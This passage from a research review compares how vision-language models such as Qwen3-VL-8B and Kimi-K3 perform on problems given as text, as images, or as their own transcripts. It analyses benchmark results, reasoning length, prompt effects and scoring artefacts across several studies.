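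PaddleOCR-VL's transcripts help Qwen3-VL-8B only with questions that test knowledge. The model answers 66 more of those 900 questions correctly from transcripts than from images. On the 600 questions about perceiving or reasoning about a separate picture, it answers 11 fewer correctly from transcripts. This decrease is small enough to be chance, but it gives no sign that misreading the questions lowered the model's accuracy on them.

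## Do models recover when they answer from their own transcript?

Many models recover, at least on problems whose words contain all the information. In the transcript condition, a model answers from its own typed copy of the words in the image. The copy contains only what the model got from the image, so if accuracy returns to its level on the original text, missing information can't explain the lower accuracy on images. Some models score much lower from their own transcripts, though, and several of the largest changes in both directions probably come from prompts and scoring.

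### Splitting the loss on MATH-500

Lau and colleagues used MATH-500 to test whether models recover accuracy when they answer from their own transcript of the image. The last two columns split each model's accuracy gap between text and image into the gap between text and transcript and the gap between transcript and image.

| Model | Text | Transcript | Image | Text − transcript | Transcript − image |
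|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 45.07 | 44.73 | 37.27 | 0.34 | 7.46 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.87 | 52.93 | 39.93 | −2.06 | 13.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.80 | 64.80 | 58.27 | −1.00 | 6.53 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.53 | 76.40 | 70.87 | −0.87 | 5.53 |

For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the calculation is:

50.87 − 39.93 = (50.87 − 52.93) + (52.93 − 39.93)

10.94 = −2.06 + 13.00

The first term is negative because the model did better with its own transcripts than with the original problems, even though the transcripts held no extra information and about 7 percent of them contained errors. The gain may be chance, since 2.06 points is about ten problems and the standard error would be about 1.5 points if 60 results had changed. Format may also matter, because a model that copies a formula can use its usual notation, which may suit it better than the dataset's.

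Whatever raised the transcript score also inflates the second term, so the 13.00 points probably overstate what this model loses by working from the image, and expressing the two terms as shares of the gap makes little sense.

Averaged over the four models, the first term is −0.9 points and the second is 8.1, for a total loss of 7.2 points. Square images increased the average loss to 10.8 points, with terms of 1.2 and 9.6. The first term rose by 2.1 points, so a little over half of the 3.6-point increase came from worse transcripts.

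### Two passes or one response

Sun and colleagues compared the transcript condition, which takes two passes, with asking the model to transcribe and solve in one response.

| Model | GSM8K: image | One response | Two passes | ARC: image | One response | Two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.51 | 77.86 | 68.16 | 95.48 | 97.70 | 97.18 |
| InternVL3-8B | 42.53 | 0.00 | 87.87 | 90.27 | 0.00 | 70.73 |
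| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.30 | 87.64 | 94.47 | 92.66 | 66.04 | 71.93 |
| Pixtral-12B | 8.11 | 0.00 | 55.12 | 61.77 | 0.00 | 38.74 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 24.79 | 18.50 | 20.17 | 89.42 | 34.47 | 66.55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 94.92 | 0.00 | 96.13 | 90.02 | 94.62 | 94.37 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.71 | 17.97 | 94.77 | 91.04 | 44.11 | 71.50 |

On GSM8K, InternVL3-8B scores 42.53 percent when it answers from images and 87.87 percent when it transcribes them first and answers from the transcript, so it can evidently read the problems and do the arithmetic. But it scores only 78.01 percent on the original typed problems. Its transcripts can't be better than the originals, so something in the prompt or format must account for about 10 points of the rise. Qwen3-VL-8B gives a cleaner result, with 93.56 percent from typed text, 30.71 from images and 94.77 from its own transcripts.

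In one response, InternVL3-8B scores zero on both GSM8K and ARC, although random guessing would get about a quarter of the ARC questions right. Yet it scores 30.58 percent on GPQA in one response, close to its 32.81 percent from images. Qwen2.5-VL-32B answers 94.62 percent of ARC questions correctly in one response but none of the GSM8K questions.

Sun and colleagues conclude that current models don't naturally transcribe and then reason in one response. More likely, the zeros occurred because the responses stopped after the transcript or because the scoring program didn't find the answers. For example, if the program takes the first number in a response, it would take the 6 from "6 trays" in the transcript of the baker's problem and mark the response wrong, even if the response ended with the correct answer, 33.

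GPT-5.2 is the clearest example of a model that does worse when it answers from its own transcript. Its GSM8K accuracy falls from 96.51 percent when it answers from the image to 68.16 percent when it transcribes the image first and then answers from the transcript, a net loss of 374 problems. The model can read the words, since it solves nearly every problem from the image, so something else in the first pass or the second prompt must have caused the drop. For example, the transcript might have left out the instruction about the form of the answer, or the model might have solved the problem instead of copying it. Checking a sample of the transcripts would help settle this.

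On ARC, five of the six open models score between 19.5 and 23.0 points lower when they answer from their own transcripts than when they answer from images. Such similar losses in models of different ability suggest a common fault in the procedure, perhaps in how the answer options are passed from one run to the next. On MMLU, which is also multiple choice, InternVL3.5-8B instead rises from 62.27 percent with images to 80.75 percent with transcripts, well above its 63.97 percent with the original text. Like the zeros for code after transcription, these scores are poor evidence about reading or reasoning.

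On SQuAD, whose images are Wikipedia screenshots, models also score lower from transcripts than from images. The drop is 1.0 to 6.5 points across all five models other than GPT-5.2, which is excluded because its image score is doubtful. The smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

### Mixed results in REST

Van Sprang and colleagues also told models to transcribe the question before solving it. Their main results cover nine models on four sets of questions. Accuracy rose in 15 of the 36 comparisons, fell in 19 and stayed the same in two.

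When it answered from its own transcript, Qwen2.5-VL-32B gained 10.1 points on the algebra puzzles, recovering most of the 12.0 points it had lost with images. Gemma 3 12B had lost 8.0 points on the same puzzles and lost another 5.3. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gained 9.1 points on GSM-Symbolic, about a third of its loss there. DeepSeek-VL2-Small lost 13.1 points on MMLU. GPT-5-mini gained a little on all four sets.

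Van Sprang and colleagues take the inconsistent gains as further evidence that misreading doesn't explain their results. But their comparison includes only questions that each model had transcribed correctly, which left little misreading to fix. The comparison therefore tests whether writing the words down helps a model that can already read them.

The scoring may also have penalized transcription. Responses were limited to 1,024 tokens, or 2,048 for the puzzles, and an answer in the wrong format counted as wrong. Copying an 800-character question takes roughly 200 tokens, a fifth of the smaller limit.

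### When the transcript uses up the room

In *Transcribe, Then Reason*, Li and Shi (2026; Noah Shi, not the Shi who measured the read-use gap) studied a much longer task, in which the transcript takes up space that the rest of the task also needs. They asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to review recorded talks and scanned papers, and checked each review against about 50 facts from the source. Across 21 cases, reviews written from the model's transcript covered 77 percent of the facts, compared with 65 percent for reviews written directly from the recording or page images.

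For eight of the sources, Li and Shi also asked for the transcript and the review in one response. Three responses ran out of room before the review began. Four of the other five reviews covered fewer facts than the two-pass reviews.

A larger thinking allowance helped less than a second pass. On one lecture, the single-pass review covered 77 percent of the facts with the default allowance and 81 percent with the largest, while the two-pass review covered 98 percent. The model used the extra thinking to plan its review and never wrote out the source.

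Li and Shi offer their explanation only for long reviews. It could also apply to the longer REST questions, but a GSM8K problem takes few tokens to copy, so running out of tokens would explain the zeros only if the output limit was very low.

### Recognising an answer and using it

The read-use gap comes from an experiment in which models did not have to search for the relevant passages. Shi took 300 questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and Natural Questions and kept only the passages needed to answer each one. Shi rendered these passages as images with letters about 6 pixels tall, then enlarged the same images to make the letters 9, 15 or 24 pixels tall.

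Each model answered from the original text, from the image and from its own transcript, and was told to reply with only a short phrase. A question counted as recognised if the correct answer appeared word for word in a second transcript, made with a different prompt. This avoided using the same transcript both to select the questions and to answer them.

These are the results with 15-pixel letters. All columns except the last cover only the questions that each model recognised.

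| Model | Recognised | Image | Transcript | Text | Read-use gap | Transcript − image, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 62% | 41.4 | 52.7 | 57.0 | 11.3 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 70% | 46.4 | 60.3 | 64.6 | 13.9 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84% | 55.7 | 66.4 | 70.8 | 10.7 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 88% | 59.5 | 73.5 | 74.6 | 14.0 | 11.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 65% | 56.1 | 68.4 | 69.9 | 12.2 | 5.3 |
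| Gemma 3 12B | 80% | 58.9 | 66.0 | 68.0 | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 65% | 69.9 | 68.4 | 80.6 | −1.5 | −5.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 66% | 63.8 | 69.8 | 74.9 | 6.0 | −1.0 |
| Glyph | 60% | 72.1 | 62.0 | 78.8 | −10.1 | −9.7 |

Qwen3-VL-8B answered about 27 more of its 253 recognised questions correctly from transcripts than from images, a gap of 10.7 points (95 percent interval 4.7 to 16.6). On the other 47, it did slightly better with images, since a transcript that lacks the answer is little help. Over all 300 questions, the advantage of transcripts is clearly above zero only for the three larger Qwen3-VL Instruct models.

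Larger Qwen3-VL models don't have smaller gaps, but they gain more from transcription overall, because their transcripts contain the answer more often.

When Qwen3-VL-8B answered wrongly from the image, it usually picked the wrong item from the passage, such as Brazil instead of Germany. Seventy-one percent of its wrong answers appeared word for word in the transcript.

Shi also tested the model on invented records that gave four people a password, a city and a pet each, with questions such as "What is Kate Clark's password?" On the records whose name and answer the model transcribed correctly, it scored 98.4 percent from transcripts and 83.0 percent from images. Prior knowledge can't explain this gap because the records were invented. About half of the wrong answers belonged to another person or category, but 29 percent were close misspellings of the right answer. Some of the gap therefore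 comes from the model misreading, when it answers, text that it transcribed correctly.

Shi tested whether extra tokens alone would help. On 180 questions, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 53.9 percent when it answered directly from the image, 58.9 when it transcribed and answered in one response, and 61.1 when the prompt included both its transcript and the image. When Shi started the model's response with filler instead, it scored 51.7 with a row of dots as long as the transcript and 45.6 with a transcript of a different question. The benefit evidently comes from having the right words, and in this test transcribing and answering in one response produced most of the gain.

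### Larger letters for use than for recognition

Answering from an image requires larger letters than recognizing the text does. On the questions that Qwen3-VL-8B could answer from text, recognition rose from 49 percent with 9-pixel letters to 86 percent with 15-pixel letters, then levelled off. At 15 pixels, accuracy was 64 percent from the image and 79 percent from the model's own transcripts. Accuracy from the image reached 81 percent only at 24 pixels.

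Increasing the size from 15 to 24 pixels multiplies the number of visual tokens by (24 ÷ 15)², or about 2.6, and reduces the read-use gap on recognised questions from 10.7 to 3.8 points. The 32-billion-parameter model still has a gap of 5.8 points at 24 pixels.

Transcribing may improve the reading itself. Most of these images are blurry enlargements of tiny text, and a model that transcribes them can use each word it writes to help it read the next, whereas a model that answers in a short phrase has no such help. The different thresholds therefore don't prove that recognition and use are separate abilities, as Shi argues.

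### What thinking models do differently

None of the thinking models has a read-use gap clearly above zero, but at least two of them still score lower from images than from text. On the questions it recognises, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking scores 80.6 percent from text and 69.9 percent from images, a loss of 10.7 points. Its read-use gap is near zero because it scores no better from its own transcripts than from the images. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking loses 11.1 points from text to image, compared with 15.1 for the Instruct edition.

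Shi measured the effect of thinking within the same model by inserting an empty thought, which forced the model to answer at once. GLM's accuracy fell from 69.9 to 51.5 percent when it answered from images, but only from 68.4 to 62.8 percent when it answered from transcripts, so its read-use gap rose from −1.5 to 11.2 points. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's gap rose from 6.0 to 13.1 points. This is better evidence than a comparison of separately trained editions, although an empty thought is an unusual input for a model trained to think.

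With thinking on, 87 to 88 percent of the traces contained at least six consecutive words from the model's own transcript. To find out which words mattered, Shi edited the traces, gave each one back to the model as its thinking and let it answer from the image.

| Text inserted as the model's thinking | GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.8 | 51.5 |
| Full trace | 67.9 | 67.5 |
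| Quoted evidence, including the answer | 61.1 | 62.6 |
| Quoted evidence without the answer | 52.8 | 50.3 |
| Reasoning, including the answer | 67.4 | 65.6 |
| Reasoning without the answer | 47.7 | 52.8 |
| Only the answer | 62.7 | 64.4 |

The edited traces kept most of the benefit of thinking when they stated the answer, right or wrong, that the model gave after its full trace, and none when they left it out. Shi concludes that thinking helps by putting the answer into words.

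The test's design partly guarantees that conclusion. If a trace already contains the model's final answer, the model can repeat it, and deleting the answer removes the result of whatever work produced it. The edits can't show how the model first found the answer.

When Shi inserted the correct answer as the whole thought, the two models gave that answer 90 and 94 percent of the time. When the thought was a wrong name or number from the same passage, they gave that wrong answer only 23 and 37 percent of the time. This suggests that the models don't simply repeat whatever the thought contains, though the wrong suggestions did lower their accuracy.

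The models also answered from their own transcripts with thinking turned off. They had written these transcripts without seeing the question, so they couldn't have singled out the answer in them. They still recovered 71 and 65 percent of the benefit of thinking, which is stronger evidence that having the information in words helps.

Instruction-tuned models also benefit when the answer appears in words. Listing the answer in the question with three alternatives from the passage cut the average gap across five models from 16.7 to 8.6 points. This result covers only questions whose answers couldn't be identified from the list alone.

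### Real pages and long documents

Transcripts improve accuracy little or not at all on clear scans of real pages. Shi gave eight models whole documents at 48 DPI, then gave them two relevant pages again, either as images or as the model's own transcripts. When these two pages were at 144 DPI, using transcripts instead of images changed accuracy by −4.5 to +1.6 points on 576 questions about text, and no model clearly gained. When they were at 48 DPI, the three larger Qwen3-VL models gained 5.7 to 7.1 points, but InternVL3.5-8B, Gemma 3 12B and GLM gained nothing.

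Models with larger read-use gaps on a shared set of 76 recognised questions tended to gain more, or lose less, from transcripts at 144 DPI, with a rank correlation of 0.86. But Shi predicted in advance which models would gain, and was right about only three of the seven.

Transcripts can also lose information that isn't in the words. On 144 DPI pages where the answer was in a picture, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 14.8 points lower when it answered from its transcript than when it answered from the page image.

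Shi built ALOUD, a method for documents compressed into small images. The model finds pages that are likely to be relevant at low resolution, transcribes enlarged copies of them, and answers from selected passages of the transcript. At about fivefold compression, this raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 27.7 to 54.8 percent, close to the 58.5 percent it scored when given the original text.

Much of this gain comes from finding the right passages. The model scored 44.0 percent when given the same passages as enlarged images, and 10.8 points higher when given them as transcripts. But the images used only about half as many tokens. When Shi cut the transcripts to the same number of tokens, their advantage fell to 1.3 points, which could be chance.

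### Kimi-K3 on whole articles

Ge tested the transcript condition on Kimi-K3, a large thinking model, using QuALITY's multiple-choice questions about long articles. The model transcribed all 115 articles and recovered 99.8 percent of the words on average. It then answered 2,086 questions three times each from the text, its transcripts and the images.

| Input | Accuracy | Output length relative to text |
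|---|---|---|
| Original text | 94.79 | 1.00 |
| Own transcript | 94.66 | 0.97 |
| Image | 92.41 | 2.09 |

When the model answered from its own transcript, it regained 2.25 of the 2.38 accuracy points it had lost with images, and its reasoning returned to about the length it had with the original text. Even on articles where it transcribed less than 98 percent of the words, it didn't reason at greater length from the transcript than from the original. Lost words therefore can't explain most of the extra reasoning or the lower accuracy with images.

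Text length may explain why Kimi-K3 gained from answering from its own transcript while other thinking models had small read-use gaps. Shi's models had only a few relevant sentences to copy into their traces, whereas QuALITY articles average about 5,900 tokens. A model thinking about one question is unlikely to write out the whole article.

Full transcription also cost 12 percent more in total than using the original text, even when all the questions about an article shared one transcript. Transcribing each article took about 12,300 output tokens. Ge tried a cheaper version in which the model found and transcribed the relevant passage within its answer, but this didn't help with hard questions.

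### Looking up an answer and working one out

The read-use gap doesn't directly explain why models lose accuracy on mathematics. Shi's questions sometimes require facts from two or more passages, but the answer is always a phrase in the evidence, so the model has to choose the right phrase. The number 33 doesn't appear in the baker's problem, so a transcript can't contain it and Shi's test for recognition wouldn't apply. If 33 appears in a reasoning trace, the model has already done the multiplication and subtraction.

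The two kinds of task do share a first step, since a model has to pick out 6, 18 and 75 and keep track of what each number means. Attaching a number to the wrong object would be like giving one person's password for another's. Such errors could contribute to the loss on MATH-500, where scores averaged 8.1 points higher with transcripts than with images, but mistakes later in the working could also cause a similar loss.

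Li and Shi asked models to find six numbers among 8 to 32 facts on a page and add them up. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost perfect from both text and images. Claude Opus 4.7, with extended thinking off, got 82.5 percent of 80 sums right from text and all of them right from images. Its 14 errors from text were small addition mistakes. Li and Shi suggest that the image led the model to write out the numbers before adding them, which would give it the benefit of a transcript without being prompted to write one.

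## Do models reason less or more when the problem is an image?

Researchers have observed both. Sun and colleagues found that two instruction-tuned models wrote far less from images than from text, while Ge found that thinking models wrote up to 3.5 times as much from images. The first result comes mostly from short problems and the second from long documents. The studies also used different prompts. The wording of the prompt probably explains most of the 63 points that Qwen3-VL-8B lost on GSM8K when the problems were shown as images.

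### Short answers to short problems

Qwen3-VL-8B's responses averaged 618 characters when the problem was typed text and 32 when it was an image. Pixtral-12B's averaged 115 and 23. Sun and colleagues report lengths for only these two of their seven models, so the two ends of their "5–19×" shorter range are each one model's ratio.

The two tags required around the answer take up 17 characters, so a 32-character response has only 15 left, too few to show any working. Pixtral also wrote little when the problem was given as text, averaging 98 characters per response without the tags.

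In the one example that Sun and colleagues print, a hiker has covered 6 miles of a 12-mile trail in 2 hours and wants to average 4 miles per hour over the whole trail. She has to finish in 12 ÷ 4 = 3 hours, so she has 1 hour for the last 6 miles and must walk at 6 miles per hour. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote out these steps when the problem was typed, but gave only the number 12 when the problem was shown as an image.

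The correct response in this example is 618 characters long, the same as the reported average. The researchers may have picked a response of average length, or they may have mistakenly reported the example's length as the average. Either way, the accuracy scores suggest that the model often skipped its working, since it solved far more of the GSM8K problems from its own transcripts than from the images.

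### What the error categories show

Sun and colleagues sorted wrong answers using grounded theory, a social science method that builds categories from the data instead of fixing them in advance. GPT-5.2 first described 1,000 errors and proposed 415 labels. It then compared more errors with the labels, while a person approved or rejected each change to the labels, until 50 errors in a row needed no new label. A person grouped the remaining labels into broad categories, which GPT-5.2 used to classify up to 150 errors for each model on each task, 4,195 in total.

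Calculation errors made up 11.1 percent of errors when the problem was text and 16.7 percent when it was an image. The share of format errors rose from 5.9 to 8.0 percent, while the shares of factual and reasoning errors barely changed. Sun and colleagues conclude that images don't impair a model's knowledge or logic but lead it to skip the steps that would have caught arithmetic mistakes.

The first half of that conclusion doesn't follow from the shares. On MMLU, Qwen3-VL-8B got 21.56 percent of questions wrong when they were shown as text and 28.99 percent wrong when they were shown as images, about a third more. If factual errors kept the same share of all errors, their number also rose by about a third.

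The rise in calculation errors may come partly from the mix of tasks. Qwen3-VL-8B made 85 errors on GSM8K from text and 914 from images. If the 150 errors that GPT-5.2 classified for this model and task were sampled at random from all input conditions, about 7 came from text and 76 from images with no typed instruction. The same calculation for MMLU gives 41 from text and 56 from images.

Suppose half of GSM8K errors and 5 percent of MMLU errors are calculation errors in both formats. Calculation errors would then make up 12 percent of this model's text errors across the two tasks and 31 percent of its image errors, even though the image hadn't changed the kinds of mistakes it makes on either task.

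An answer with no working shown is also hard to classify. The prompt told GPT-5.2 to use the calculation category for any error involving numbers, and to use the category for misread questions only rarely. If a model misread 18 rolls as 13 in the baker's problem and wrote only "3", GPT-5.2 would probably classify the mistake as a calculation error.

A human annotator and GPT-5.2 agreed on how to classify 75 percent of a sample of about 50 errors. They disagreed most often about whether an error was in fact or in reasoning, and the conclusion about knowledge and logic depends on that distinction. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that their evidence doesn't fully establish that shorter reasoning causes the loss. The response lengths are better evidence of skipped steps than the error categories are.

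### Longer reasoning about long documents

Ge gave thinking models an article as text or as images, and always gave the question as text. The next table shows results on QuALITY. The length column is the models' total output when the article was images divided by their total output when it was text. The last three columns show where the extra tokens fell on questions that a model got right in both formats.

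| Model | Accuracy, text | Accuracy, image | Length, image ÷ text | Extra tokens before any answer | While changing answers | After the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 92.65 | 88.22 | 2.14 | 49% | 34% | 17% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 91.66 | 87.04 | 1.53 | 70% | 12% | 18% |
| Kimi-K3 | 94.73 | 92.51 | 2.07 | 53% | 27% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 93.85 | 91.24 | 2.47 | 59% | 27% | 14% |
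| Glyph | 79.29 | 68.07 | 1.13 | 61% | 13% | 26% |

When the letters were smaller, Qwen3.8-27B wrote 3.48 times as much from images as from text. Glyph, which its developers trained on images of text, had the smallest increase in length but lost the most accuracy.

Ge located the extra tokens by splitting each trace into three phases, at the first sentence that settled on an answer option and at the last change of option. Most of the extra reasoning, 74 to 86 percent, came before the model settled on its final answer, so the models weren't mainly double-checking. In a separate annotation, Claude Opus 5.5 agreed on this share but placed the first answer earlier, so the split between the first two phases is less certain.

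Some traces consisted mostly of the model wavering between answers. In the 10% of cases where Qwen3.8-27B's reasoning grew most, it changed its answer an average of 5.8 times when the problem was an image and 0.5 times when it was text.

A few very long responses account for much of the increase. For Kimi-K3, Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash, the longest tenth of responses to images contained 51 to 61 percent of the tokens in all responses to images. When a response was in the longest tenth, the next attempt at the same question was also in the longest tenth 43 to 58 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent expected by chance. So the length depends partly on the question and partly on random variation between attempts.

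The worst case was a counting task in LongBench, a collection of tasks on long documents. When Kimi-K3 was given the task as images, 26 percent of its responses reached the 16,000-token limit, compared with none when it was given text. Because of such cases, the totals don't represent ordinary questions well. On QuALITY questions that Kimi-K3 got right in both formats, its responses to images were typically about 1.45 times as long as its responses to text.

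Compression alone doesn't explain the extra reasoning. Ge rendered the articles for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 28-pixel type, so that the images took about as many tokens as the text. The model still wrote 1.55 times as much for images as for text on QuALITY, and 2.26 times as much on LongBench. The size of the letters matters too, since the ratio on QuALITY was 2.47 with 20-pixel type. The ratio on LongBench fell less, from 2.59, and some prompts there were worded differently for text and images.

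### Does a thinking phase explain the difference?

Ge suggests that both results could reflect the same difficulty. When an image is hard to use, a model without a thinking phase may answer hastily, while a thinking model may reason for longer. But the studies differ in several other ways, as three results for Qwen models show.

| | Sun and colleagues | Lau and colleagues | Ge |
|---|---|---|---|
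| Model | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
| Type | instruction-tuned | instruction-tuned | thinking |
| In the image | a short problem and the instruction | a competition problem | a long article |
| Instruction | put only the final answer in the tags | reason step by step | answer with just the letter |
| Length from text | 618 characters | 949 tokens | about 700 tokens |
| Length from image | 32 characters | 985 tokens | about 1,500 tokens |

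The middle column shows that an instruction-tuned model doesn't have to answer early. In Li and Shi's addition test, Claude Opus 4.7 with extended thinking off even seemed to write more when the problem was an image.

The other half of the explanation is that thinking models reason for longer to overcome the difficulty. If that extra reasoning is useful, limiting it should lower accuracy more with images than with text. Ge tested this by asking models to keep their thinking within a set number of tokens. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a limit of 300 tokens lowered accuracy with text by only 0.18 points, while limits of 300 and 1,000 lowered accuracy with images by 1.2 to 1.6 points. A limit also lowered Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy with images by 3.5 points. Kimi-K3's accuracy fell by about 0.3 points in both formats, so most of its extra reasoning seems to have done little good.

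These limits were only requests, and Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still wrote 1.6 to 2.2 times as much from images as from text. Shi tested other models more strictly, by replacing the thinking phase with an empty thought. The result was similar, with two thinking models losing more accuracy from images than from their own transcripts.

GLM-5.3-Flash doesn't fit the explanation well. In tests on 200 questions, it wrote an average of 17 tokens at the lowest effort setting and 1,073 at the highest when the problem was text, and 42 and 2,136 when it was an image. Its accuracy was 9.5 to 14 points lower with images at every setting, so longer reasoning evidently didn't make up for whatever the model failed to get from the image.

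Harder questions don't always produce a larger relative increase in reasoning. Qwen3.8-27B wrote 3.7 times as much from images as from text on the easiest fifth of the questions, but only 1.4 times as much on the hardest fifth. Part of its extra reasoning looks like a fixed amount needed to find things in an image, which raises the ratio most when the question itself needs little reasoning. Kimi-K3 wrote about twice as much from images at every level of difficulty.

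### How much of the GSM8K loss comes from the prompt?

In the GSM8K test by Sun and colleagues, each problem is followed by a request to enclose only the final answer in tags. The prompt doesn't include a request for working, and a model could interpret it as a request for the answer alone. The wording is the same for text and images, so it can't by itself cause a loss of accuracy on images. But it leaves open whether the model should work through the problem, and Qwen3-VL-8B apparently handles this differently when the problem is an image. It may have been trained to give short answers to questions about images.

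The same prompt may have kept Qwen2.5-VL-7B from showing its work in either format. It scored 19.48 percent from text and 24.79 percent from images on GSM8K. In REST, van Sprang and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the model scored 84.4 percent from text and 82.1 percent from images on GSM-Symbolic. Different prompts and answer formats are a better explanation for the 65-point difference between the text scores than GSM-Symbolic's new names and numbers, which are unlikely to make the problems that much easier.

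When told to reason step by step, most models in REST lost little accuracy from reading these word problems as images. The median loss among the 15 models was 2.4 points. The 15 didn't include InternVL3-8B, which had lost 35.48 points on GSM8K, but they did include the 2-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of InternVL3, which scored 1.0 and 1.8 points higher from images than from text.

The closest comparison for Qwen3-VL-8B itself is MATH-500, where it lost 4.7 points with a step-by-step prompt from Lau and colleagues. If it would lose about as much on GSM8K with such a prompt, then roughly 58 of the 63 points, or more than 90 percent, come from giving an image to a model that hasn't been told to show its work.

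This is only a rough estimate, because the two studies used different problems and answer formats. Lau and colleagues also typed the instruction, whereas in the GSM8K test it was part of the image. But this can't explain much of the difference, because when Sun and colleagues typed the instruction, the model's GSM8K score rose by only 9 points. They recommend step-by-step prompts for images but did not test them.

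With a step-by-step prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Phi-4 and Phi-3.5 still lost between 18.6 and 28.9 points on GSM-Symbolic. Liu and colleagues compared five prompts and found that asking for step-by-step reasoning changed little for Qwen3-VL-8B but substantially improved InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy on MMLU and MMMU. The effect also varies by task. Many MMLU and MMMU questions test knowledge, so a model has less to gain from writing out its work than on GSM8K. A prompt that raises the score on images doesn't necessarily narrow the gap with text, because it may also raise the score on text.

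### Equally long answers can still be worse

Shorter answers can't be the whole explanation, because models also lose accuracy when they write nearly as much. On MATH-500, the three other models that Lau and colleagues tested lost 5.5 to 10.9 points of accuracy on images, though they wrote only 2 to 5 percent less than they did from text. Those reductions are far smaller than the drop from 618 characters to 32. Similar averages could hide differences on particular problems, and the 2,048-token limit cut off the longest responses in both formats.

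One of their examples shows a long answer that misses a step. Qwen3-VL-8B had to find the values of x for which this function is defined, using base-10 logarithms:

f(x) = (2 − x) ÷ log(2 − log(x − 2))

When given the problem as an image, the model correctly worked out that x must lie between 2 and 102, and then tested several values near the ends of that range. Its answer contained plenty of working, including a section headed as a double-check, but it never checked whether the denominator could be zero. This happens at x = 12, because log 10 is 1 and log(2 − 1) is 0. When given the problem as text, the model made this check and excluded 12.

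Lau and colleagues also tried asking models to describe the image in detail before solving the problem.

| Model | Text | Image | Image, describing it first | Own transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 45.1 | 37.3 | 37.5 | 44.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9 | 39.9 | 52.1 | 52.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.8 | 58.3 | 57.9 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.5 | 70.9 | 71.2 | 76.4 |

Describing the image recovered the whole loss for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and almost nothing for the other three. With square images, InternVL3.5-1B also gained 5.1 points, but the two largest models gained nothing. All four did about as well from their own transcripts as from the original text, so a description evidently isn't a reliable substitute for an exact copy. Shi likewise found that starting a response with the model's own transcript helped more than starting it with a row of dots, so the content of what a model writes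 before its answer matters more than the length.

A thinking phase doesn't guarantee small losses on reasoning tasks either. Liu and colleagues found that Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking lost 1.3 points (a net 4 correct answers) on the 300 perception questions in VISTA-Bench and 13.3 points (a net 40) on the 300 reasoning questions.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers could give Qwen3-VL-8B the GSM8K problems as text and as images, with the same typed instruction. They would need three versions of that instruction: one that requires an immediate answer, one that requires step-by-step working, and one that lets the model choose between the two. The first version is the most important addition because if the model scored about 31 percent from text when it had to answer immediately, as it did from images, skipping the working would be enough to explain its low score from images.

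The share of the loss that comes from skipped working would then be:

(loss with free choice − loss with required working) ÷ loss with free choice

If showing problems as images lowered accuracy by 63 points when models could choose whether to write out their working, and by 5 points when they had to, requiring the working would remove 92 percent of the loss. GSM8K's 1,319 problems are enough to measure this precisely. Even if the switch from text to image changed whether the answer was correct on a quarter of them, the standard error of each loss would be 1.4 points.

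Another condition could keep the free-choice prompt but start the model's response with a neutral sentence, such as "I will work through this step by step." If that alone restored accuracy, it would suggest that the model has trouble starting to reason from an image, not completing the reasoning.

Researchers could test the explanation based on thinking by running the Instruct and Thinking editions of Qwen3-VL-8B on the same problems, first alone and then with their facts scattered through a long article. If the Thinking edition wrote more from images only when the article was there, document length would explain the increase better than model type. For each run, researchers should report the average length, the median length and the share of responses that reach the limit, since a few runaway responses can double the average while most stay the same.

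## Where inside the model do the two inputs diverge?

The tests so far compare a model's inputs with its outputs. To find where inside the model a rendered problem starts to fare worse than a typed one, researchers have to examine the model's intermediate vectors, which they can do only with open models.

Every layer of the language model updates the vector at each position in the sequence. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and neurons then transform that information. Researchers call the vector after a given layer a hidden state. After the last layer, the output head turns the hidden state into a score for each possible next word or word piece.

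Some tests change something inside the model and measure the effect on its answers. Others only measure a property of the model's internal activity, which may rise and fall with accuracy without causing it.

| Test | What researchers do | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Vector matching | compare the vectors of words and images | correlation across models |
| Attention cutting | stop the answer from drawing on the image in chosen layers | intervention |
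| Logit lens | decode a hidden state into words | observation |
| Circuit analysis | replace the activity of chosen components | intervention |
| Reasoning subspace | measure how far a state points in certain directions | correlation across problems |
| Patching | insert states from another layer or another model | intervention |

### Do words and pictures of words have similar vectors?

Van Sprang and colleagues took 1,000 samples from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They gave each model the label as typed text, the photograph, and an image of the written label. For each input they averaged the token vectors, then compared the averages by cosine similarity:

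similarity = (ī · t̄) ÷ (‖ī‖ × ‖t̄‖)

Here ī is the average vector of the image tokens and t̄ is the average vector of the text tokens. The result is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. A model's matching score is the share of images for which the most similar of the 1,000 labels is the right one. The researchers computed this score at every layer, matching images to words and words to images, and kept the best layer.

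Models with higher matching scores were also more consistent on REST. Written labels matched typed words better than photographs did, as one would expect.

The comparison covers the 11 open models among the 15 in REST. Ten of them form five pairs, each from one model family, such as the two sizes of InternVL3, so there are closer to six independent cases. Better training could raise both scores without one causing the other. A label is also much simpler than a word problem.

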